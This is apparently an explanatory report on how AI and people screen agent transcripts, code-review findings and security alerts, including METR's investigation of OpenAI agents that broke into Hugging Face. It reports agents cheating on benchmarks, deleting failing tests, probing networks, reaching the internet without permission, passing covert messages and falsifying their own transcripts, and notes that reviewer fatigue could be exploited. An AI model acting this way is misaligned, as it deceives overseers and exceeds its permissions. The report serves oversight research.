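In each test case, the researchers hid six related harmful requests among about 600 conversations. On the biology cases, a monitor that read conversations one by one had an average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) near zero, while Meerkat reached 0.14 with the model Qwen3.5. That is far better than chance, but an investigator would still have to read many harmless conversations. Meerkat's advantage was smaller for cheating on coding tasks, which a single transcript often reveals.

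Meerkat's searches were also unreliable on hard cases. In ten attempts at one case involving hacking, it ranked the harmful conversations better than chance once at the lowest level of effort and five times at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there are no harmful conversations.

When the same finding appears in many transcripts, the number of repeats can be important. If 300 runs use the same trick, an investigator needs to read only one entry, but that entry should include the count and link to all 300 runs so that a widespread problem doesn't look like an isolated one.

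Meerkat also found cheating in real test results, in 16 of 464 successful runs of the CyBench hacking exercises. This is the 3.4 per cent base rate used earlier, about four times the rate in previous audits.

Stein and colleagues also examined 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of AI agents. The entry's developers had given the agent instruction files, which clearly contained the correct answers for two tasks. The researchers replaced the result of every run that mentioned an instruction file with the result from the next-best entry using the same model. The top entry's success rate fell from 81.8 to 71.7 per cent, which would put it in 14th place. This drop may overstate the effect of the cheating, because some of the files may not have contained an answer.

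## Choosing how many findings to show

After deduplication, the author in the online-shop example still has 17 findings, which would take 85 minutes to read. An author with ten minutes will not get to most of them, so the order of the findings and the length of the list both matter.

### Value per minute

A finding is worth showing if

chance it is right × harm avoided × chance the reader acts > cost of reading it

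This rule is close to the one that Trębacz and colleagues proposed for OpenAI's comments. It adds the chance that the reader acts, because a correct finding that the reader ignores prevents nothing. It leaves out the damage from acting on a wrong finding, which a company should subtract if mistaken repairs could break working code.

The rule considers one finding at a time. When time is short, every minute spent on one finding is a minute lost to the others, so the list should run in order of value per minute of reading. Suppose four findings are left, and harm is measured in minutes of later work:

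| Finding | Chance it is right | Harm avoided | Chance the author acts | Expected value | Reading time | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on an empty basket | 90% | 200 | 90% | 162 | 3 min | 54 |
| Customer charged twice | 50% | 600 | 80% | 240 | 6 min | 40 |
| Leak of customer data | 20% | 3,000 | 50% | 300 | 10 min | 30 |
| Duplicated code | 95% | 30 | 60% | 17 | 5 min | 3 |

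All four findings are worth more than the time they take to read, but together they take 24 minutes and the author has ten. If the list starts with the most harmful fault, the author spends all ten minutes on the data leak, for an expected saving of 300 minutes. If it starts with the findings most likely to be right, the author reads about the duplicated code and the crash, for an expected saving of 179 minutes, and has no time for the double charge. If it starts with the findings worth the most per minute of reading, the author reads about the crash and the double charge in nine minutes, for an expected saving of 402 minutes.

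This order isn't always best, because reading only part of a finding is usually no use. With 13 minutes, the author would do better to read about the crash and the leak, which are worth 462 together, but the rule would pick the crash and the double charge. For a short list, a program can try every combination.

The inputs are harder to get right. Xu and colleagues and curl's maintainers found that an AI model's own confidence and severity ratings can be unreliable. A company could instead use its records of similar findings, but past action rates can be misleading. If developers act on few security warnings because they have grown tired of them, a ranking that uses action rates will push those warnings down the list, and developers will see even fewer. For serious faults, it may be safer to leave the chance of action out of the ranking.

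Reading time is easier to change. If the agent wrote a test that reproduced the data leak, the author might check the finding in four minutes instead of ten. Its value per minute would rise to 75, the highest of the four, without counting the extra certainty the test provides.

### A reviewer who tires

These sums treat the last minute of reading as being as good as the first. Emre Turan drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the paper that compares guards passing five and 500 actions a day. He simulates a person who approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets through those below a threshold and escalates the rest, meaning that it passes them to the person. If the reviewer's load so far is ℓ actions and their capacity is C, their chance of catching a dangerous action is

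r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20 per cent. If C is 25, reliability falls to 50 per cent at the 50th review and reaches the floor at the 65th.

Turan ran 125 actions through this model with different thresholds.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
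|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action can get through either because the guard lets it pass or because a tired reviewer approves it. With a capacity of 25, the best policy leaves more than a third of the actions to the guard and does 15 percentage points better than sending everything to the reviewer.

The percentages in the table are weak evidence of how a real team would perform, because Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and tested no people. He also labelled the 125 actions himself. He chose mostly hard cases, and two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, a far higher share than a working team would see. The labels are also debatable. When he had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, it called 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

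The model is more useful for working out how extra escalations do harm. A reviewer's reliability never drops below 20 per cent, so adding a review at the end of the queue can only help. An extra escalation does harm only if the reviewer reads it before a dangerous action and is more tired when they reach that action. If reviewers could always read the riskiest cases first, escalating more would never let more dangerous actions through in this model.

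Permission requests from agents can't be reordered, because each needs an answer when it arrives. Someone could therefore exploit reviewers' fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. Finished transcripts and code-review findings can be reordered, and for those a good order matters more than a short list, unless the length itself puts readers off, as extra reminders seem to have done with clinicians.

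Turan credits his main ideas to two earlier methods from learning to defer, a field that trains systems to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to give to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents the first, DeCCaF, designed for teams with limited capacity to check possible bank fraud. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A third program then distributes a batch of alerts to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

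Those limits can change who should get which case. Suppose Ana judges 95 per cent of one kind of alert correctly and 90 per cent of another, while Ben judges 90 and 60 per cent correctly. There is one alert of each kind, and each person has time for only one. Ana should take the second kind, even though she is more accurate on the first, because Ben is much less accurate on the second. Together they would then make 1.8 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.55 if they swapped.

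Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF in six scenarios with nine simulated analysts and a fraud-detection model, and report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. In one scenario, it was not clearly better than assigning alerts at random.

The second method, FALCON, accounts for the expert's fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated experts sorting images, with accuracy that rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one set of tests, accuracy started at 70 to 90 per cent and could fall as low as 40. FALCON counts the cases it has given the expert, so it can send a hard image while the expert is fresh but sort an equally hard one itself later in the session.

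FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume a constant expert, on four sets of images and at every division of work the researchers tried. But the test favored FALCON, because the simulated experts tired along the same family of curves it had trained on. These experts also never recovered within a session, so the results can't help a team decide when its reviewers need a break.

### How code-review agents choose

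Companies that sell code-review agents have had to choose a cut-off without good measurements of fatigue. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, however good its best findings are. They add that many apparent faults come from misreading what the author wanted, and that even a correct finding may not be worth reading, such as a spelling mistake in a comment in a private research notebook.

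The right balance between catching problems and avoiding false alarms depends on who reads the output. When OpenAI uses automated checks to train its coding models, no developer has to read each result, so the company prefers checks that catch as much as possible and tolerates their false alarms.

Giving an agent better information can improve both precision and recall. When GPT-5 had only the changed lines, it found many important faults but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. A company whose agent raises too many false alarms may therefore gain more by giving it more context than by hiding its weaker findings.

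The agent's action rate of 52.7 per cent can't show whether OpenAI chose the right cut-off, because the company has not published a comparison with a version that shows more or fewer findings.

All the main products sometimes post nothing. OpenAI's agent comments on 36 per cent of the changes that the cloud version of Codex writes by itself. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026) reports that Copilot leaves no comments in 29 per cent of reviews, on the principle that "Silence is better than noise", and averages about 5.1 comments per review. According to company figures in InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's agent reports something on 31 per cent of changes shorter than 50 lines, compared with 84 per cent of very long changes. None of these companies says how often a review without comments missed a serious fault.

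When there are no comments, authors also need to know whether the agent found nothing or never ran. Anthropic's agent records a result on the proposed change even when it finds nothing, and labels reviews that failed or timed out.

Companies can also shorten the list by severity. Codex posts only P0 and P1 findings on GitHub, the two most urgent levels, according to OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic's agent sorts findings into important faults, minor faults (called nits) and faults that predate the change. Its documentation suggests that teams cap the nits, for example at five, and give only a count of the rest.

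Showing only findings above a severity cut-off doesn't limit reading time, because a bad change may contain 30 urgent faults. Capping the list at five findings limits the reading, but would hide three urgent faults in a change that had eight. Capping only the minor findings keeps every urgent fault on the list, as long as the agent rates severity correctly.

An agent can also review the same change several times and keep the findings that recur. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's user forum, quotes the coding company's description of an early version of its agent, Bugbot. That version made eight passes over each change, with the edits in a different random order each time, and dropped any finding that appeared in only one pass. Another model then checked the remaining findings for false alarms.

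If the passes were independent, a fault that each pass finds with probability a would survive with probability

1 − (1 − a)⁸ − 8a(1 − a)⁷

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no pass finds it and that exactly one does.

| Chance that one pass reports it | Chance that at least one of eight does | Chance that it survives the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (an obvious fault) | 99.6% | 96% |
| 10% (a subtle fault) | 57% | 19% |
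| 5% (a random false alarm) | 34% | 6% |

Voting removes most random false alarms and keeps nearly all the obvious faults, but it also removes about two-thirds of the subtle faults that the eight passes found. Passes by one model tend to share mistakes, and voting keeps false alarms that recur. Changing the order of the edits presumably helps vary the mistakes.

Cursor judges Bugbot by the share of its reported faults that are resolved by the time the change is merged. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports a rate of 52 per cent in July 2025 and 78 per cent in a later analysis of public projects, which also gives 47 per cent for GitHub's Copilot and 45 per cent for Codex. These figures come from Cursor, which competes with both products and used an AI model to identify which faults had been resolved.

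Zhao treats the unresolved findings as false positives, but the resolution rate measures precision no better than other action rates do. Any company could also raise its resolution rate by posting only the findings it is most confident in.

### Evidence from breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can direct human attention well comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial assigned 105,934 women to either this standard screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and helped radiologists look for signs of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

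In the final results, published in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

AI support also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44.3 per cent in an interim analysis of 80,033 women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. A review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, adds that about 90 per cent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, so each examination had about 1.1 readings on average instead of two, which accounts for the reduction.

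The researchers could estimate how many cancers each group had missed, because missed cancers tend to show up later. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard screening group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a much higher rate in the AI group.

The trial supports giving risky cases more attention, but it did not test hiding any cases. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, however low its score, whereas nobody reads a finding that a code-review agent holds back. A closer equivalent in software would have one person read every change and a second person read the risky ones. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of help in spotting cancers, because the AI group had both.

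A mammogram is also very different from a flag written in prose. Radiologists are specialists who look at the image itself and do the same short task many times a day, whereas a developer has to follow an argument about code and decide whether it is sound. Tumours also don't adapt to the software that looks for them, while Trębacz warns that a coding model could learn to write code in ways that its reviewer misses. This is a particular concern at OpenAI because Codex both writes and reviews code.

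### Serious faults among the findings held back

In the example with four findings, the author never read about the possible data leak. It had only a 20 per cent chance of being real, but if real it would have done more harm than the other three faults together. Showing only confident findings would also hide it, and a vote among several passes might too. The findings shown were a good use of the author's ten minutes on average, but leaving this one out could still lead to a leak of customers' data.

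The company might not notice that its filter was hiding correct findings that are hard to check. Hiding these may raise the action rate, and hiding wrong findings raises precision, so the usual measures can improve while serious faults get through. The code's author may also trust the code more because the list of findings is short. Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the agent's approval.

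The usual answer is to log everything the filter holds back and have people read a sample. Suppose a filter holds back 10,000 findings a month, five of which describe real and grave faults. Someone reads 300 of the 10,000 at random, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. The chance that the sample includes even one of the five is

1 − (1 − 300/10,000)⁵ ≈ 14 per cent

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, the company would have to read about 4,500 findings, which would take about 750 hours. Reading that many would remove most of the benefit of filtering.

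Random samples are much better at revealing common mistakes than rare ones. If 5 per cent of the hidden findings were real faults, a sample of 300 would contain about 15, enough to show that the cut-off was too strict. If the sample contained none, the true share would probably be below 1 per cent. But among 10,000 hidden findings, that could still be nearly 100 faults, and the sample would not show how serious the worst of them was.

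Sampling works better if it concentrates on findings that would be serious if true. Suppose the agent rates 500 of the 10,000 findings as possibly serious, and these include four of the five real ones. If readers spend the same 50 hours on 270 of those 500 and 30 of the other 9,500, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. The fifth, which the agent underrated, has a 0.3 per cent chance of being in the sample. The 30 are worth reading as a rough check on the severity ratings. A single serious fault among them would be a strong warning that the agent has underrated others, since each of the 30 represents more than 300 unread findings.

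Even this sample would miss nearly half of the serious faults that the agent rated correctly. It may also come too late unless someone reads it before the code goes into use.

Whenever a fault causes trouble in live software, the company can also search the log to see whether an agent had reported it and the filter had hidden it. This check takes little work. It resembles the count of cancers between screenings, and it focuses on faults that did real harm. It can't prevent the first incident, and it misses faults that no agent found or that nobody has noticed yet.

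A sample can also correct what an agent learns from its readers. Anthropic uses developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to tune its agent, but developers can't rate a comment that was never posted, so the ratings alone would not reveal that the agent had wrongly stopped posting one kind of finding. Alves and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for people, giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time. Otherwise the best analysts may get the hardest cases and appear to perform badly, and the system may not detect changes in someone's abilities.

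The company could also run more automatic checks on uncertain but possibly grave findings before it decides what to show. Suppose a second check of the data leak either raised its chance of being real from 20 to 80 per cent or lowered it to 1 per cent. At 80 per cent, the finding would be worth 120 per minute and would go to the top of the list. At 1 per cent, it would be worth 1.5, and the author could reasonably skip it. The check would need to be reliable, though, and even the best AI filters tested at Tencent discarded some real bugs.

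## Writing and placing findings so that people read them

Companies can make people more likely to act on a finding by changing its wording, or where and when it appears, without improving the system that raises it. Much of the evidence comes from static analysers at large software companies. These tools follow fixed rules, so the results may not carry over fully to AI-written findings.

### Infer at Facebook

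Facebook's static analyser Infer looks for faults such as those that make phone apps crash. At first it checked the company's whole Android codebase every night and listed the issues it found. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them. The engineers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of Infer's reports were wrong. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Infer instead commented on proposed changes during code review, engineers fixed over 70 per cent of the issues it reported. An older Facebook post put the figure at around 80 per cent.

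The near-zero rate is based on very few issues, but chance can't explain so large a gap. Even if engineers had fixed one of 20 issues, the true rate would probably be below about 22 per cent.

Facebook's engineers gave two main explanations. The first is that someone busy with one problem has to switch to another to deal with a report, whereas people in code review are already thinking about the code. The second is that it can be hard to find the right person to handle a fault in old code, whose author may have left, but for a fault in a new change it is usually whoever made the change. Infer is also meant to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, because a comment that arrives an hour later may miss the discussion.

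However, the switch also changed which faults developers saw. The nightly list covered all the code, while Infer's review comments normally cover only faults that the change introduces. Old faults have already survived testing and use, so they tend to matter less. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in which Google developers considered 74 per cent of the issues they saw while compiling code to be real problems, but only 21 per cent of those in code that had already joined the main codebase. A fix also takes less work while the author is still editing the change. Facebook did not test these differences separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from timing alone.

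Lists can still work for people whose job is to go through them. Another Facebook analyser, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy faults. Its most reliable kinds of finding go straight to the code's author as comments, less certain ones go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go onto a list for the security team. Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe faults during code review and 122, more than a third of the total, through the list. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that ordinary engineers, by contrast, receive reports about code already in use as tasks, and one engineer can easily have hundreds waiting.

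### Google's effective false positives

Google's experience suggests that moving findings into code review isn't enough. In 2006 the company began running an analyser called FindBugs every night and putting the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44 per cent but fixed only 16 per cent. Google then posted the warnings in code review. This approach later worked for Infer, but it failed at Google. Developers lost confidence because too many warnings seemed useless, and colleagues who had set different filters saw different results. Google dropped the system in 2011. Sun and colleagues found that AI code-review agents have had similar trouble.

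On its next platform, Tricorder, Google judges each check by how developers respond to its findings. Sadowski and colleagues call a finding an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no positive action. This definition includes correct findings that nobody understands and excludes wrong ones that prompt developers to make the code more readable. Checks that appear in code review must produce fewer than 10 per cent effective false positives, a limit that Sadowski first chose somewhat arbitrarily.

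Google measures this with two buttons. Code reviewers can press "Please fix", and either they or the author can press "Not useful", which sends a complaint to the team that owns the check. If the ratio of complaints to requests for a fix passes 10 per cent, Google switches the check off until its owners improve it. In January 2018, people pressed "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, a ratio of roughly 5 per cent. But a developer who scrolls past a finding presses neither button, so the share of findings that people ignore could be much higher.

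The rule encourages teams to explain correct findings better, but they can also meet it by dropping findings that are hard to explain. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), an engineer's summary of an article about the commercial analyser Coverity, reports that Coverity avoids highly sophisticated analyses for this reason. That may be sensible for ordinary bugs, but it would be dangerous for an AI monitor, whose most important flags may concern complicated behaviour. Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security and privacy faults than for other kinds, because missing one can do so much harm.

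### The parts of a finding

Suppose a code-review agent checks the payment code of the online shop and posts this comment:

> Consider improving the error handling in this function. There may be potential issues with the retry logic that could lead to unexpected behaviour in certain scenarios.

The author can't tell what is wrong or how to find out. A better comment on the same fault would have six parts:

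| Part | Rewritten comment |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the bank replies slowly, the shop charges the customer twice. |
| Location | Payment file, line 212, where the code tries again. The cause is on line 205, which creates a new payment reference for each attempt. |
| Evidence | The attached test delays the bank's reply by six seconds and records two charges of £40. |
| Consequence | Customers pay twice, and staff have to refund them by hand. |
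| Proposed fix | Create the reference once, before the first attempt. |
| Confidence | The test gave the same result in ten runs. It used a simulated bank, and the real one may reject duplicates. |

The new comment is far longer, but the author can understand the problem from its first sentence and check it by running a test.

The clearest evidence that the wording of a claim matters comes from a check Google introduced in 2014. It warned developers when they gave a text-formatting function more values than it had placeholders for. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders. The warning was right each time, because the function recognised only %s placeholders and the developers had used other kinds. The team rewrote the message to say so, and the complaints stopped. This was a single message with no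 comparison group, but the check stayed the same, so the new wording is the likely cause.

The evidence on location is weaker, because the AI tools that commented on particular lines and got higher action rates also differed in other ways. Pointing to a single line may also not be enough. Infer found a fault in the encryption software OpenSSL that would cause a crash on one line but originated several procedures away, and its explanation of the connection had 61 steps. A useful comment on such a fault would give both places and the main steps between them.

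The best support for including evidence in a finding is the Google DeepMind experiment, in which quoted sources helped raters. A test that reproduces the fault should be even more useful, because the reader can run it without trusting the agent's interpretation. But the test must check the right thing. If the simulated bank in the example behaves differently from the real one, the double charge may never happen in practice.

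No study here isolates the effect of stating a bug's consequence. Zoncolan's comments explain how an attacker could exploit the bug and refer to past incidents, and people act on about 80 per cent of its findings, but Facebook did not compare these comments with shorter ones. Stating the consequence may also lead people to fix fewer bugs. Many of the FindBugs warnings described real bugs that weren't important enough to repair, and a developer who knew this could move on sooner.

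Developers seem much more likely to act on a finding that comes with a ready-made fix. At Google, they applied about 3,000 of Tricorder's automatic fixes a day. Google also sent developers fixes for old code, although they had largely ignored warnings about such code. Of those surveyed, 57 per cent were happy to receive the fix, 41 per cent were neutral and 2 per cent were unhappy, and the code's owners eventually approved all the changes. These were simple faults that a program could repair mechanically. An AI-written fix for a more complicated fault needs careful checking, as curl's maintainers found.

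Confidence may be more useful for deciding where a finding goes than for persuading its reader. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has several AI models review each transcript from its tests. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, justifies its rating and cites the relevant messages by number. CAISI reports results only for detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Zoncolan similarly uses the reliability of each kind of finding to decide who should see it. Showing readers a confidence score can backfire, as it did when DeepMind's raters saw one beside a wrong verdict.

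### AI feedback on peer reviews at ICLR 2025

The ICLR experiment mentioned earlier is the largest randomised test of written AI feedback in this area. The conference received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had an AI system comment on the reviews that researchers wrote of one another's papers. It checked for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks, and questions that the paper already answered. The feedback appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, when the paper was presumably still fresh in their mind. The paper's authors never saw the feedback, and reviewers could ignore it.

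Two copies of the AI model drafted feedback, and a third merged the drafts. A fourth removed mistakes and petty points to avoid overwhelming or annoying reviewers, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Four automatic tests then checked that the feedback offered a constructive suggestion, addressed the reviewer and not the paper's author, added something to what the reviewer had written, and followed the format. If the feedback failed a test, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing.

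| | Selected for feedback | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 22,467 | 22,364 |
| Needed no feedback | 2,692 | – |
| Feedback failed the tests | 829 | – |
| Received feedback | 18,946 | – |
| Revised by the reviewer | 5,031 | 2,103 |

More than 20,000 reviews were selected for feedback, though the paper's summary describes them all as having received it. Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. This gap of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good. Counting every selected review gives a difference of at least 13 points, which is still a clear effect.

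Reviewers used about 18 per cent of the individual suggestions, based on an AI model's comparison of the reviews before and after. Among reviewers who made revisions, those who received fewer suggestions used a larger share of them. This may be because short lists get more attention, but the researchers did not vary the length at random, and short lists may have gone to reviews with simpler problems.

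Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. This probably overstates the typical benefit, because Thakkar and colleagues chose reviews where the reviewer had used more than 60 per cent of the suggestions. Authors' replies were 6 per cent longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, but the difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant.

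People can use feedback in very different ways. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The AI system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer added both word for word. Both reviewers would count as having used the feedback, although the first evidently looked at the evidence and the second may just have accepted the wording.

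The trial can't show how much the automatic tests helped, because nobody received feedback that had failed them. The demand for evidence did have a visible drawback. The system rarely reported that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, because it had to be certain and quote a passage to prove it.

### Summaries in place of raw logs

A code comment refers to a few lines that the reader can open, but *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* notes that a single AI agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. People who oversee agents therefore often read an AI-written summary instead.

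*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates possible harm and cites representative interactions. If 300 interactions averaged 100,000 tokens each, the first step could shrink 30 million tokens to about 90,000.

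Like Meerkat, hierarchical summarisation can expose harm that no single interaction reveals, such as thousands of harmless-looking clicks that together defraud advertisers. It also caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically mentioned such attempts.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 per cent accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. At that accuracy rate, about 12 of the 300 summaries behind a report would be too inaccurate. Reports on overall patterns are harder to assess. If a report seemed to describe misuse, a reviewer read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This catches false alarms well, but if a report wrongly made a user look harmless, nobody would open the originals, so the check could miss the most serious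 errors.

Other tools let investigators search transcripts directly. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Inspect Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, using small programs that each look for one thing, such as refusals. Each result comes with the model's explanation and links to the relevant messages, according to documentation from Meridian Labs. The research organisation Transluce describes similar links in its tool Docent in *Search and clustering*.

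These links can get lost when one summary is based on another. Docent can write reports in several steps, and Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step can cite only the material passed directly to it. If the final step receives only summaries, its citations lead to those summaries, and the reader has to trace each claim back through the earlier steps to reach the transcripts.

### How METR and Redwood read the Hugging Face transcripts

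METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard this reading can become. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents behind the July breach of Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read them.

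The team gave most of the reading to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents", using free model credits from OpenAI. During the investigation, OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, but the three people could not read faster to match. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the final report was 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

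The agents searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour. For each stretch of text, a model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote up its conclusions. The team did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks.

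The team checked what it could by hand, but some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception also missed cases in which agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team later searched for that behaviour specifically and found at least 96 cases.

Summaries could mislead without saying anything false. One reported that an agent had described a harmful change as innocent, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent that reviewed the case for the team suggested that the first reviewer might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the team's overall impression may be too charitable.

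GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading, and it had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The team found no case of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study the related question of whether a model can fairly audit others from the same company.

METR also had to check whether it had the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen largely by searching for signs of the attack. When the team tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their senders, it found only three in that set. OpenAI later estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and supplied a much larger set.

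The team then repeated the test with 100 random messages and found the likely sender of 99. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on their main message board. That is slightly too confident, because one failure in a sample of 100 supports a figure of about 95 per cent. Another caveat is that AI agents did the tracing. Still, without such a test, the team might have mistaken a third of what happened for all of it.

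METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. But nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

### What makes a summary checkable

Suppose an AI system searches 1,300 ordinary coding transcripts, each short enough for a person to read. A summary that reports "several agents deleted failing tests" gives its reader almost nothing to check. This version is better:

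> In 14 of the 1,240 transcripts searched, the agent deleted a test that its code had failed. Links lead to all 14 passages, and a person has read five of them. A person also read 60 of the other 1,226 transcripts, chosen at random, and found no more cases. The search left out 60 transcripts that end early.

The links should go to the original passages, because a link to another summary gives the reader only another AI-written account. Even the original passages may be false. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of its transcripts contained falsified sections, although those it found were small and obvious. Where possible, investigators should check important passages against records that the agent could not alter. METR did something similar when it checked its estimated times for agents' actions against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

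The counts show how common the behaviour was, how much a person has confirmed and how much the search could have missed. If 60 random transcripts contain no further cases, up to about 5 per cent of the rest could still contain one. That would be around 60 missed cases, four times as many as the search found.

This kind of check is impractical for transcripts as long as METR's, since a two-million-token transcript would take about 100 hours to read. Investigators could read random passages instead, but an agent may delete a test in a single line, which they would almost certainly miss.

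## What happens after a person has read a flag

A person can read a correct flag, investigate it and still let the problem continue, as happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since changed what staff must do when they are unsure about a serious alert. Anthropic has reconsidered when an agent should wait for a person's approval.

### OpenAI's alerts before the breach

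OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several early signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a makeshift message board in a shared software service and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The 27 June alert came from a conventional security tool that had detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were passing messages through the shared service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

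The service failed late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the breach until 20 July, after another alert.

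The responders in June knew about the message board. At least eight days later, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware that it existed or that the agents' messages were important, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI says people investigated both alerts and found much of what mattered, but misjudged what it meant and did not pass it on. It does not blame the number of alerts. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier alerts is the company's own.

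The June decision is easier to criticise now than it was at the time. Hacking is expected during a hacking test, so the alert resembled the benign triggers that security analysts dismiss every day. But tracing the activity to a test did not show that the agents were staying within its limits. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

### Pausing when staff are unsure

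OpenAI has since extended its AI monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

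| Situation | If work continues by default | Under OpenAI's rules for the gravest alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff show that the flag is false | Work continues | Work continues |
| Staff are unsure | Work continues | Staff pause the work |
| Nobody responds | Work continues | Work will stop automatically, once OpenAI finishes building the system |

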